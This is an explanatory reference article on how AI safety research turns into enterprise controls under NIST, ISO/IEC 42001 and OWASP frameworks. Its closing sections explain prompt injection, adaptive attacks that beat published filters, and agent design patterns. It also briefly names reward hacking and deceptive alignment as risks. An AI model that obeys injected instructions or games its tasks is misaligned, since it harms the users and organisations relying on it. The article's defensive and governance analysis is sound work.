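# Which AI Safety Research Findings Become Enterprise Controls

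## How a research finding becomes a control

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems go wrong and how to prevent it. Researchers publish papers showing, for example, that a model obeys instructions hidden in a web page or behaves differently when it recognises a test. Companies that use AI often encounter these findings as entries in a framework, which is a published set of risks, practices or controls that organisations follow, usually by choice. A control is a specific measure that an organisation takes to reduce a risk, written so that someone can check whether it is in place. For example, "Two people must approve any payment above 10,000 euros" is a control, but "Use AI responsibly" is too vague for an inspector to check.

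Before a research finding becomes a control, several groups rewrite it for different readers, and part of it can be lost each time. They do this mostly in working documents. West, Hubbard and Friedman, of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, distinguish operational frameworks from high-level governance documents such as the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by governments on AI risk. A company can turn an operational framework into procedures, but it can do little more than agree with a declaration.

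### Four families of frameworks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and has no certification. *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (NIST, 2023) is for "AI actors", which include organisations that design or develop AI and those that only deploy or operate it. The core of the framework consists of four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, and applies at every stage of an organisation's work. Under Map, a company works out where a particular system will operate and what could go wrong there. It assesses those risks under Measure and decides what to do about them under Manage. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) counts 72 items across the four functions. The items describe results but don't prescribe how to achieve them. The first, in Saxton's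 paraphrase, is to understand, manage and document the legal and regulatory requirements for AI.

Version 1.0 of NIST's framework was still current in late 2026, and Saxton's cross-reference of November 2026 uses it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still carried a notice in mid-2026 that the revision was under way.

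Two further NIST publications matter here. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, wrote the Generative AI Profile, a voluntary companion for systems that produce text, images and the like. It has twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions, each tied to one of the four functions. The other publication is a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which is the study of attacks on AI models and defences against them. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and four co-authors put out a draft of its newest edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. Its purpose is to give later standards and practice guides a common language, so it sits a step before controls. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems". SI stands for super intelligence, the term US federal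 agencies have used for all AI since an executive order of September 2026; it does not imply superhuman ability. (The older name survives in places. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency renamed and last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".)

The second family comes from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard against which an outside auditor can certify an organisation. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes its structure. The main clauses set out a management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation runs and improves its AI work. Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives, and Annex B explains how to implement them. A certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit each year in between.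 The standard applies to organisations that provide or produce AI and to their customers and partners. The auditor examines the organisation's processes and does not certify individual AI systems. The standard does not define unacceptable risk, which is left to context, contract or law. Its companion, ISO/IEC 23894, adapts ISO's general risk-management guidance to AI, but organisations cannot be certified against it.

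The third family comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for ranked lists of software weaknesses. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots) reached its third version in early August 2026. OWASP (2026) wrote it for developers, software architects, security teams and the executives in charge of them. First on the list is prompt injection, text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. A separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications dates from December 2025. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. According to the security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the LLM list is for a model that serves as a component inside an application, and the agentic list is for a model that has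 tools and memory and can set off consequences elsewhere.

Both OWASP lists are voluntary, and neither is a certifiable standard in the ISO sense. However, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) announced a programme to recognise and certify organisations that put the agentic list into practice. OWASP also says that its *AI Exchange*, a free 384-page guide, has shaped ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security.

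Vendors and industry associations make up the fourth family. Google publishes the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), and Microsoft and Cisco publish their own guidance. All of it is voluntary and aimed largely at people who build or run AI systems. Vendors revise this guidance often and whenever they choose. *AI Security Moves to Blast Radius Containment* (Blake, 2026), a short trade-press article, dates the latest SAIF update to January 2026. Guidance in one family also draws on guidance in another. Sotiropoulos and colleagues point out, for example, that Microsoft's account of how agents fail cites OWASP's list of agentic threats.

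The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has come closer than the vendors to the format auditors use. Version 1.0.3 of its AI Controls Matrix has 243 controls, which Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists by code and title, for example "Independent Assessments" and "Output Validation". A title is weak evidence of what a control covers, though. Under "Output Validation", the Open Security Architecture page discusses cryptographic signatures for model files, a different subject from checking a model's output.

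Organisations face pressure to follow these documents even though they are voluntary. According to Dhiman, US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline. Colorado's original AI statute, which the state replaced in 2026, recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. The European Union's AI Act is outside the four families because it is binding law. Its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027.

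### The parts of a control

Computer security had a settled idea of a control long before language models. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a general catalogue of controls. It considers both a control's functionality, meaning the strength of the mechanism, and its assurance, meaning the degree of confidence that the mechanism works as intended. For a locked door, functionality is how hard the lock is to pick, and assurance is the reason to believe that somebody locks it every night. NIST has been preparing "overlays" for AI, which are selections of controls from the catalogue adapted to AI systems.

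A complete control has six parts: the risk (what could happen, and to whom), the objective (the outcome the organisation wants), the required action, the person responsible, the evidence the action leaves, and a test that lets an outsider use that evidence to check whether the control works. The last two parts provide most of the assurance, but research papers almost never include them, because a researcher's job ends with showing that something happens.

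No family supplies all six. An item in the AI RMF is mostly an objective. An OWASP entry pairs a risk with recommended actions, but the company must add a responsible person and a test. ISO/IEC 42001 is strong on responsibility, evidence and audit but leaves much of the technical substance to the organisation. This is one reason companies combine them. Dhiman proposes a single library of controls and body of evidence that would serve the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU law.

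### One finding, from paper to procedure

Language models invent facts. A researcher can show this by asking a model questions with known answers and counting the false replies. Suppose the study also finds that the false replies are as fluent and confident as the true ones. This second result is the mechanism by which errors get past readers, who cannot identify them by tone. It matters more to a company than the error rate, which will change with the next model.

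Next, the finding needs a name. OWASP files it under "Misinformation", and the entry is broader than the experiment. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises it, the category covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent. Invented facts are one cause, next to ambiguous prompts and biased data. (The White House used the same word when it told NIST what to delete from the AI RMF. There it probably refers to the political argument over false claims in public debate, so a search for "misinformation" across frameworks will turn up two different subjects.)

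For the 2026 edition, OWASP based three-quarters of each risk's ranking on a vote of practitioners and one-quarter on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Research papers do not directly set the rank. Misinformation was near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list, and the entry rose from ninth to seventh. A finding that practitioners have not yet run into, and that does not appear in an incident database, would have a hard time getting onto such a list, however good the experiment behind it.

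Next, someone has to write down what to do. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, the entry in the previous edition, first recommends retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application looks up relevant passages in a trusted database and gives them to the model with the question. It then recommends fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, the 2026 advice includes requiring outputs to be based on authoritative, current sources and having the model verify claims before it acts. This is closer to a control because an inspector can ask which sources are used and check that the verification step exists.

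The last rewriting happens inside the company. For example, a manufacturer whose assistant answers customers' warranty questions might finish with the following control, in which the figures are illustrative.

| Part | The manufacturer's accuracy check |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant states a warranty term that does not exist, and a customer or employee acts on it |
| Objective | At most 2 per cent of answers lack support in the current warranty document |
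| Required action | The assistant attaches the clause it relies on to every answer. Each month a reviewer compares 200 randomly drawn answers with the warranty. If more than four lack support, staff take over those questions until a new sample passes |
| Responsible person | The head of customer support |
| Evidence | The dated sample, the reviewer's verdict on each answer, and a record of every handover to staff |
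| Test | An auditor repeats the comparison for 20 answers from one month and confirms that staff took over after every failed sample |

The check addresses the mechanism because the reviewer compares each answer with the document and ignores how convincing it sounds. But an assistant with a true error rate of 4 per cent, twice the limit, would still pass about one month in ten, because a random sample of 200 answers would contain four errors or fewer. The reviewer also finds mistakes only after customers have read them. That may be tolerable for a chatbot, but it may not be for an agent that issues refunds, because the agent will have paid the money before the reviewer finds the mistake.

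Two older security practices cover part of that gap, and both recur throughout the frameworks. Least privilege means giving a person or system only the access its task requires. For example, a warranty assistant with no access to the payment system cannot pay a claim based on a term it invented. OWASP applies the principle under the heading "excessive agency" and advises companies to minimise an agent's tools, what each tool can do, and the permissions each one has. Least privilege limits the damage an error can do, whether the error comes from an attacker, a bug or the model itself, but it does not make the model more accurate.

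Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. While a random sample shows how the assistant does on ordinary questions, a red team writes awkward ones. For example, a tester might ask what clause 14 covers when the warranty has only twelve clauses, or insist that a colleague has already confirmed the refund. The manufacturer gets a list of failures to fix and to test for again after the next model update. The list cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because the testers chose the questions in order to produce failures.

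### Developers and deployers

Like most enterprises, the manufacturer is a deployer, an organisation that uses a model someone else trained. The organisation that trained the model behind the manufacturer's assistant is the developer. Deployers and developers can have access to very different parts of the system.

A developer can inspect and change the training data, the training method and the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour). The developer can also examine the model's internal activity as it runs, compare unreleased versions, and run experiments that require retraining. If the model invents facts, the developer can train it to respond "I don't know" more often when it lacks the answer.

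A deployer that rents access to a model over the internet usually sees only the model's inputs and outputs. But it chooses which model to use and controls the standing instructions, the documents the model receives, its tools and permissions, the logs, and the points at which a person must approve an action. The deployer cannot find out why the model invented a fact, but it can supply the right documents, check the answers, and keep the assistant away from questions where a mistake would be serious.

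The same finding calls for different controls depending on whether a company develops or deploys the model. If the finding concerns a model's internals, a deployer may be able to do nothing except question its supplier. Some companies fall between the two roles. A company that downloads a model with openly published weights can examine and alter them, though it may know little about the training data. A company that fine-tunes a model takes on some of a developer's work and risks.

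The frameworks draw this line differently. NIST's term "AI actors" covers both sides. ISO/IEC 42001 distinguishes providers, producers, customers and partners, while the EU law distinguishes providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a database of more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, labels each measure by who should carry it out. Who is responsible when something goes wrong is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

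### Four outcomes

How much of a finding survives the journey into a framework's text is a matter of degree, but four words cover the range.

A finding is *adopted* when the framework contains a checkable control that addresses the mechanism the research found. For example, when a model invents facts, the mechanism is that unsupported statements look like supported ones. A requirement to compare answers with their sources and record the result would count as adoption.

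A finding is *narrowed* when a control addresses only part of the mechanism it describes. Suppose a framework requires only that companies connect the model to approved documents. An inspector can verify the connection, and the model will probably invent less. But the model can still misread a document or add something that is not in it, and the requirement does not make anyone check for these errors.

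A finding is *named only* when the text describes the risk without a control that an auditor can check, even if it defines the problem well and includes examples and advice to consider it. This usually depends on how the action is worded. An auditor can check whether a company followed an instruction to "record the source of each answer", but has nothing to examine if the instruction is to "consider the risk of false output". A named risk still has some value, because a company that works through the list must at least decide whether it applies.

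It is *absent* when neither the risk nor a control for it appears.

Each label applies to one version of one text. OWASP can adopt a finding that NIST only names, and a new edition of either text can change its label. The labels also don't show what companies do, since a certified organisation may carry out a control badly and a company may guard against a risk that no framework mentions. Leaving a finding out can also be reasonable. If only a developer could act on it, omitting it from a deployer's checklist does no harm as long as the developer does act and the deployer has some way of knowing that.

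## What counts of framework documents show

Reading one framework closely shows how its writers used a finding, but not whether other writers did the same, so several research teams have counted the topics covered in large sets of frameworks, laws and policy papers. In most of these counts, security and testing appear far more often than misalignment, where a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer and user did not intend, without an attacker causing it. The size of the gap depends on which documents a team chose, and one choice of documents reverses it.

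### How often misalignment appears

For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) selected 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025 and extracted 831 mitigations, meaning actions that make a harm less likely or less severe. They did this by hand because the language models they tried first sometimes invented, merged or skipped mitigations. They then sorted all but 16 of the mitigations into 23 groups, placing each in only one group.

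Testing and auditing was the largest group, with 127 mitigations from 12 of the 13 documents. Risk management had 125, from all 13. Model alignment, which covers technical methods for making a model follow human values and intentions, had nine. Those nine made up about 1 per cent of the total and came from five documents.

The scarcity extends beyond frameworks that companies write for other companies. Most of the 13 documents came from governments, standards bodies and research organisations, and safety researchers wrote several of them. The 13 include the *International AI Safety Report* led by Yoshua Bengio, a survey of experts on good practice at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and the Future of Life Institute's index of how AI companies handle safety. Few of the 13 are meant for ordinary enterprises, as the Unified Control Framework is.

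The way the mitigations were sorted probably explains some of the low count for alignment. A test for deceptive behaviour would presumably count as testing, and a log of an agent's actions as monitoring, although either might catch a misaligned model. The nine alignment mitigations are ways to align a model in the first place, which is mostly a developer's job. The totals also depend on how finely each document divides its advice. NIST's Generative AI Profile supplied 203 mitigations and a UK government paper on frontier AI supplied 170, together 45 per cent of the 831, while the *International AI Safety Report* supplied 26. The number of documents that include each category (five of 13 for alignment, 12 of 13 for testing) is therefore better evidence than the number of mitigations.

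Documents that share a popular heading can also mean different things by it. Saeri and colleagues found this with "risk management", and in the expert survey, 26 per cent of respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management.

Counting mitigations does not measure how detailed each one is. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, measured mention and detail separately. They used 24 risks and 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored every document on every risk. A document scored 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it described measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. "Breadth" is the share of all documents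 that scored 2 or 3 on a risk. "Depth" is the share of documents scoring 2 or 3 that scored 3.

These are the results for nine of the 24 risks, with breadth worked out from the counts.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with detailed measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
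| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 23.8% | 72 | 44.2% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 13.3% | 25 | 27.5% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

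Security appears in 48.5 per cent of the documents, and 22.0 per cent of those treat it in detail, which is 10.7 per cent of all documents. Misalignment, meaning AI pursuing its own goals, appears in 5.6 per cent, and 26.3 per cent of those treat it in detail, which is 1.5 per cent of all documents. Security therefore gets 7.3 times as many detailed treatments as misalignment and 8.7 times as many mentions. Once a document mentions either risk, it is about equally likely to treat it in detail, so the gap in detailed treatments comes from how few documents mention misalignment at all.

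The depth figures do not establish that drafters handle misalignment better than security when they address it. If the model had scored two of those ten documents lower, the figure for misalignment would be 21 per cent, slightly below the one for security. There may also be a selection effect, since the few drafters who mention misalignment probably know the most about it. If every drafter had to mention it, many might write one vague sentence, which would lower the figure.

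The counts for multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, are too small for percentages to mean much. One of the nine documents discusses these risks in detail. If a second did, the depth figure would rise from 11 to 22 per cent, the same as for security.

The category "AI pursuing its own goals" includes reward hacking, where a model scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as well as deception and the use of situational awareness to gain power. Its count of 38 documents is therefore the total for several separate lines of research. But the definition of "dangerous capabilities" also mentions deception and misaligned systems, so some of the 123 documents in that category may address part of the same problem.

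### The choice of documents

The federal documents are mostly laws, regulations, proposals for either, executive orders and agency papers. They are not the standards that a company's security or compliance team works from, so the 5.6 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often those standards mention misalignment. Many of the documents also have no reason to mention it. For example, one is a section of a flood-forecasting law that sets up a hydrology fellowship and discusses AI as a possible research priority. Hung and colleagues weighted every document equally, so that section counts as much as a major executive order, and a bill that never passed counts as much as a law in force.

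The documents come from AGORA, an archive maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AGORA covers texts that deal directly with AI and typically leaves out general laws that also apply to it, which can make a sector look less regulated than it is. In a survey of 272 experts, the median respondent called finance and insurance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30 per cent of the documents on any broad group of risks mention the sector. But banks and insurers were heavily regulated long before AI, and Hung and colleagues warn that those general rules may already cover some of the risks.

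A larger count from the same archive has similar results. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 documents in AGORA as of 23 March 2026. CSET announced the map that April in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). Security vulnerabilities appear in the most documents, followed by governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. AI welfare and multi-agent risks appear in the fewest. The similarity is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Hung and colleagues took their 684 documents and their scores from the same mapping project. If the language model misread a type of document, both counts contain the error.

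CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score the rest. Six documents is a small sample for testing a model that scores a thousand, and a systematic validation was still under way in 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that the model tends to record coverage where a document only contains governance language. Such errors matter most for risks that are rarely mentioned. If ten mentions in each category were false, the count for security would fall from 332 to 322, while the count for AI pursuing its own goals would fall from 38 to 28. Security would then have 11.5 times as many mentions instead of 8.7, so the model's known bias could mean that the real ratio is higher.

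A different set of documents produces a very different ranking. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a single-author post on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026, scored 21 documents on 29 risks, from 0 if the document ignores the risk to 3 if it has provisions with a means of enforcement. The documents included the EU AI Act, NIST's AI RMF, and the safety frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote for their own most capable models. The average over all 609 scores was 0.64. Of the eight groups of risks, "alignment and control" had the highest average, at 1.04. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks each averaged 2.3 on that group, while the EU AI Act averaged 1.3.

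One person assigned these scores, and 1.04 is barely above the score for a risk that a document only refers to. Not everything in the group did well either. Monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training or testing while holding other aims, scored close to zero across all 21 documents. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the written material on misalignment is in developers' promises about their own models. A count that leaves out those promises will make the subject look more neglected than it is. However, a company that buys a model can't carry out the promises itself and may have no way to check them.

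### Frameworks written before agents

A crosswalk, a table that lines up the contents of several frameworks, makes it easier to compare the documents that enterprises do use. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) contains one made for Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems. Its rows are eight categories of risk and its columns are 18 frameworks, including most of those this reference follows. Each cell records a close match, a weaker match or none.

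Privacy has a close match in 12 of the 18 frameworks, and security and misuse in 11. The agent category, which covers tool use and interaction between agents, has a close match in five, including OWASP's list for agentic applications and an agent profile from the Cloud Security Alliance. It has a weaker match in two, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act. The frameworks with no match for it include ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's Generative AI Profile.

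Galdon Clavell and colleagues blame timing. Agents came into use within about 18 months, while standards and laws take years, and the texts with direct coverage date from 2025 or later. That explanation is plausible for ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. But it doesn't explain why one of the five close matches in their table is AIR 2024, an academic catalogue of risks drawn from the regulations and company policies of its time.

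The matches also follow an uneven standard. For discrimination, ISO/IEC 42001 gets a close match because control A.5.2 requires an impact assessment, a general procedure that a company could use to examine an agent just as well as a hiring tool. The empty cell for agents shows that Eticas found no agent-specific text to match, not that a certified company may ignore the risks of its agents. Eticas's auditors made the matches by hand and revise them as frameworks change. The firm also sells the kind of audit that the table helps to plan.

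A crosswalk also can't reveal gaps in the coverage of risks it doesn't list. None of the eight categories is misalignment, so the table doesn't show whether the frameworks cover it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues recognised this weakness and ran one check in the opposite direction, starting from the twelve risk areas of the Generative AI Profile. Their taxonomy covered seven directly and four in part, but lacked the twelfth, intellectual property.

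### Mentions and usable controls

The three-point scale for the federal documents roughly matches the four outcomes this reference uses to judge each case. A score of 1 corresponds to "absent" and a score of 2 to "named only". A score of 3 could mean either "adopted" or "narrowed", because the scale rates how detailed the measures are, not whether they address the mechanism that researchers found. For example, a document that spends a page on protecting a model's files from theft would score 3 on security even if it omitted prompt injection, an attack that requires no access to those files. Telling the two outcomes apart requires comparing the measure with the research. A count of mentions also can't show whether a measure works or whether anyone carries it out.

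For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers tried to judge quality directly by going line by line through three documents: NIST's AI RMF, the UK data protection regulator's AI risk toolkit, and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They looked for "security concerns", meaning any recommendation that could weaken security if a company followed it as written. They found 136, with 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the UK toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. The paper's best-known figure is that the NIST framework leaves 69.23 per cent of identified risks unaddressed.

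That wording is misleading because the figure is the share of the researchers' own concerns that they considered serious. They gave each concern a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4, combined the two into a risk level, and divided the number of high and extremely high concerns by the total. They did not check how many risks from a known list NIST covers, and the calculation leaves out anything NIST handles well.

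By the paper's count of risk levels, 49 of the 78 NIST concerns are high or extremely high, and 29 are medium or low. If NIST fixed those 29 and changed nothing else, the framework would be better, but its score would rise to 100 per cent, the worst possible result.

The paper's count of serious faults in the same document also varies by as much as ten. Forty-nine out of 78 is 63 per cent, but the abstract gives 69.23 per cent, which corresponds to 54 concerns, and the discussion gives 56.41 per cent, or 44 concerns.

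The researchers agreed well on whether a concern was present. For the NIST framework, they scored 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. But the 69 per cent figure depends on how serious the concerns are, and the researchers settled differences over seriousness by discussion. Any estimate of how likely a vague phrase in a voluntary framework is to lead to a data breach depends mostly on how competent one expects the reader to be. Four outside experts reviewed a selection of the concerns, and the team dropped nine about the NIST framework after the experts judged that specialists could deal with them adequately.

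The types of fault are more informative than the percentage. Of the 78 NIST concerns, two-thirds were about processes that the framework leaves undefined (32) or ambiguous wording (20). For example, the researchers found that the framework does not specify when a system "exceeds risk tolerances" or define "acceptable limits", so an auditor would have trouble checking either one. Because the AI RMF leaves the method to the company, a subject can appear in it and be counted without giving the company anything specific to do.

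### How many organisations follow the frameworks

NIST does not issue certificates for the AI RMF or keep a register of the organisations that use it, so there is no official number of users. A survey that asks companies whether they use it would count a company that works through all 72 items the same as one that only borrowed the four headings for a policy document.

Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 are easier to count in principle, but ISO has no official total. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry compilations that put the number at about 350 organisations worldwide by mid-2026. This source is weak for an exact figure but probably good enough for the order of magnitude. For comparison, GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) reports 96,709 certificates for ISO's information security standard, more than 270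 times as many. That standard has existed since 2005, so the difference partly reflects its age.

Many more organisations say they are moving towards the AI standard. BSI, a British standards body that sells certification, reports from its own research that 26 per cent of organisations are taking steps to align with it. The share can hardly be that high among businesses in general, because only 20 per cent of enterprises in the European Union used AI at all in 2025, according to EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from Estonia's standards body. BSI's respondents were probably larger than the average business or more involved with AI, and "taking steps" can mean very little.

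A certificate may cover only part of a company. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certification in November 2024 and lists four services under it: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A count of certified organisations would include AWS once, just as it would a small firm that had certified everything it does. The rules for auditors are also recent. In July 2025, eight months after AWS's announcement, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

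## Prompt injection

Framework documents mention security more than any other subject, and framework writers took up prompt injection faster than any other security finding. Developers described the attack in 2022, and by January 2024 NIST's taxonomy of attacks had two sections on it. It has ranked first in all three editions of OWASP's list for language models. Research on defenses has had less influence. Framework writers now mostly accept that a model will sometimes obey an attacker, but they tend to let each company decide whether to redesign its system or put a filter in front of it.

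### Why models obey the wrong text

A language model receives the company's standing instructions, the user's request, and any email or web page the application adds as one stream of text. The model has learned to follow instructions, and nothing in the stream reliably shows which ones come from someone entitled to give them. NIST (2025) identifies this combination of data and instructions as what makes prompt injection possible. A conventional program keeps its instructions separate from its data. If someone enters "Delete all records" as a surname in a staff list, a well-written payroll program prints those words on a payslip.

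In direct injection, the user types the attacker's instructions, for example to get a large discount from a sales chatbot. In indirect injection, a third party puts the instructions in something the model will read later, such as an email, and the user is often the victim. According to NIST, indirect injection can make a system unavailable or cause it to give false answers, take the wrong actions, or leak private information.

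*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one term for both kinds of prompt injection, but its case studies show why a company should know which one it faces. An employee gains nothing by attacking their own email assistant, because they can already reach everything it can, but a stranger who can email that employee may gain a lot. With a public chatbot that reads only the company's own documents, the main risk comes from what customers type or are tricked into pasting.

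### From a name to first place

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, according to TechSpot. He took it from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Other people described the problem the same year, and research in 2023 extended it to content from third parties. In April 2023, Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* proposed a defence in which one model plans and a separate model reads untrusted text.

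OWASP still ranked prompt injection first in August 2026, although SC Media reported that few recorded incidents involve it. It could rank first because practitioners' votes count for more than incident data in the ranking. The low number of incidents could mean that defences work, that attackers have easier options, or that victims don't notice attacks, since an assistant that forwards a file on a stranger's instructions may leave the same log entry as one that forwards it for its user.

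"Excessive agency" is third on the 2026 list. SC Media describes it as giving an AI system more functionality, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, said in the announcement by OWASP (2026) that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Excessive agency is closely connected to prompt injection, because the damage an attacker can do with a hijacked model depends on what the model has permission to do.

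OWASP's separate list for agents also begins with this attack, under the name Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01). Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, in which hidden text caused a workplace assistant to leak data. According to the software vendor Respan, OWASP advises companies to read both lists because many real incidents fall between them.

NIST's coverage has grown with each edition of its taxonomy. Willison (2024) noted that in the January 2024 edition, NIST covered direct and indirect injection in separate sections and concluded in both that there was no foolproof solution. In March 2025, NIST still wrote that current measures don't fully protect against either. In the draft of 9 November 2026, NIST added an index of attacks on agents. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, who co-wrote the draft with Hamin, also sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's list for agents.

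### Filters and attackers who adapt

The most obvious defence is a filter, a set of rules or a second model that inspects text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. But a filter that sees only the text, much like the model it protects, has trouble telling legitimate requests from attacks. "Please send the March invoices to this address" could be a routine request from a finance manager or attempted theft by a stranger.

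In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are a user's attempts to get a model past its restrictions. Some were filters, while others changed the model's instructions or trained it to resist. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

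The difference came from how the defences were tested. Earlier researchers had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks that weren't designed for the defence being tested. A defence can do very well on such a list and still fail against an attacker who sees what gets blocked and tries something else.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, and they tested each defence on its own, so their results don't show how much effort a real attacker would need or how well several layers would work together. A filter is still worth having because it may stop careless attackers, but it isn't reliable enough to depend on.

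Even a very good filter is unreliable against an attacker who can keep trying. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99 per cent "a failing grade" in application security. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 emails has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and someone who sends 300 has a 95 per cent chance. The odds would be higher for an attacker who learns from each failure.

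There is also a theoretical reason not to expect a perfect filter. NIST (2026) announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt. The argument, set out in Vassilev (2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements that the rules cannot prove. Vassilev argues that a fixed set of guardrails likewise always fails to stop some harmful prompts.

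NIST concludes that companies should monitor and update their guardrails continuously. That is sensible, but the proof shows only that such prompts exist, not how hard they are to find. A company that updates its filter also still relies on it to detect the next attack. The alternative is to design the system so that an undetected attack can do little harm.

### Designs that expect the model to be fooled

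Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, and each gives up some flexibility.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do, or what the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't do anything that its designers left off the menu |
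| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside material | Outside text can't add an action, but it can change the content of a message that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get itself misclassified but can't affect how the system treats the others |
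| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools. Another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The reading model can return a false result, which the planner then uses without seeing it |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Outside text can still alter the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application turns a user's request into a database query, then deletes the request before the model writes its answer | The model can't use details of the request when it words the answer |

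Context minimisation helps against direct injection because it removes a customer's attempt to talk the chatbot into a discount before the model writes the quote. Some practitioners favour planning first. The guide *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends using it with other controls, since a fixed plan doesn't cover every risk of an agent with tools.

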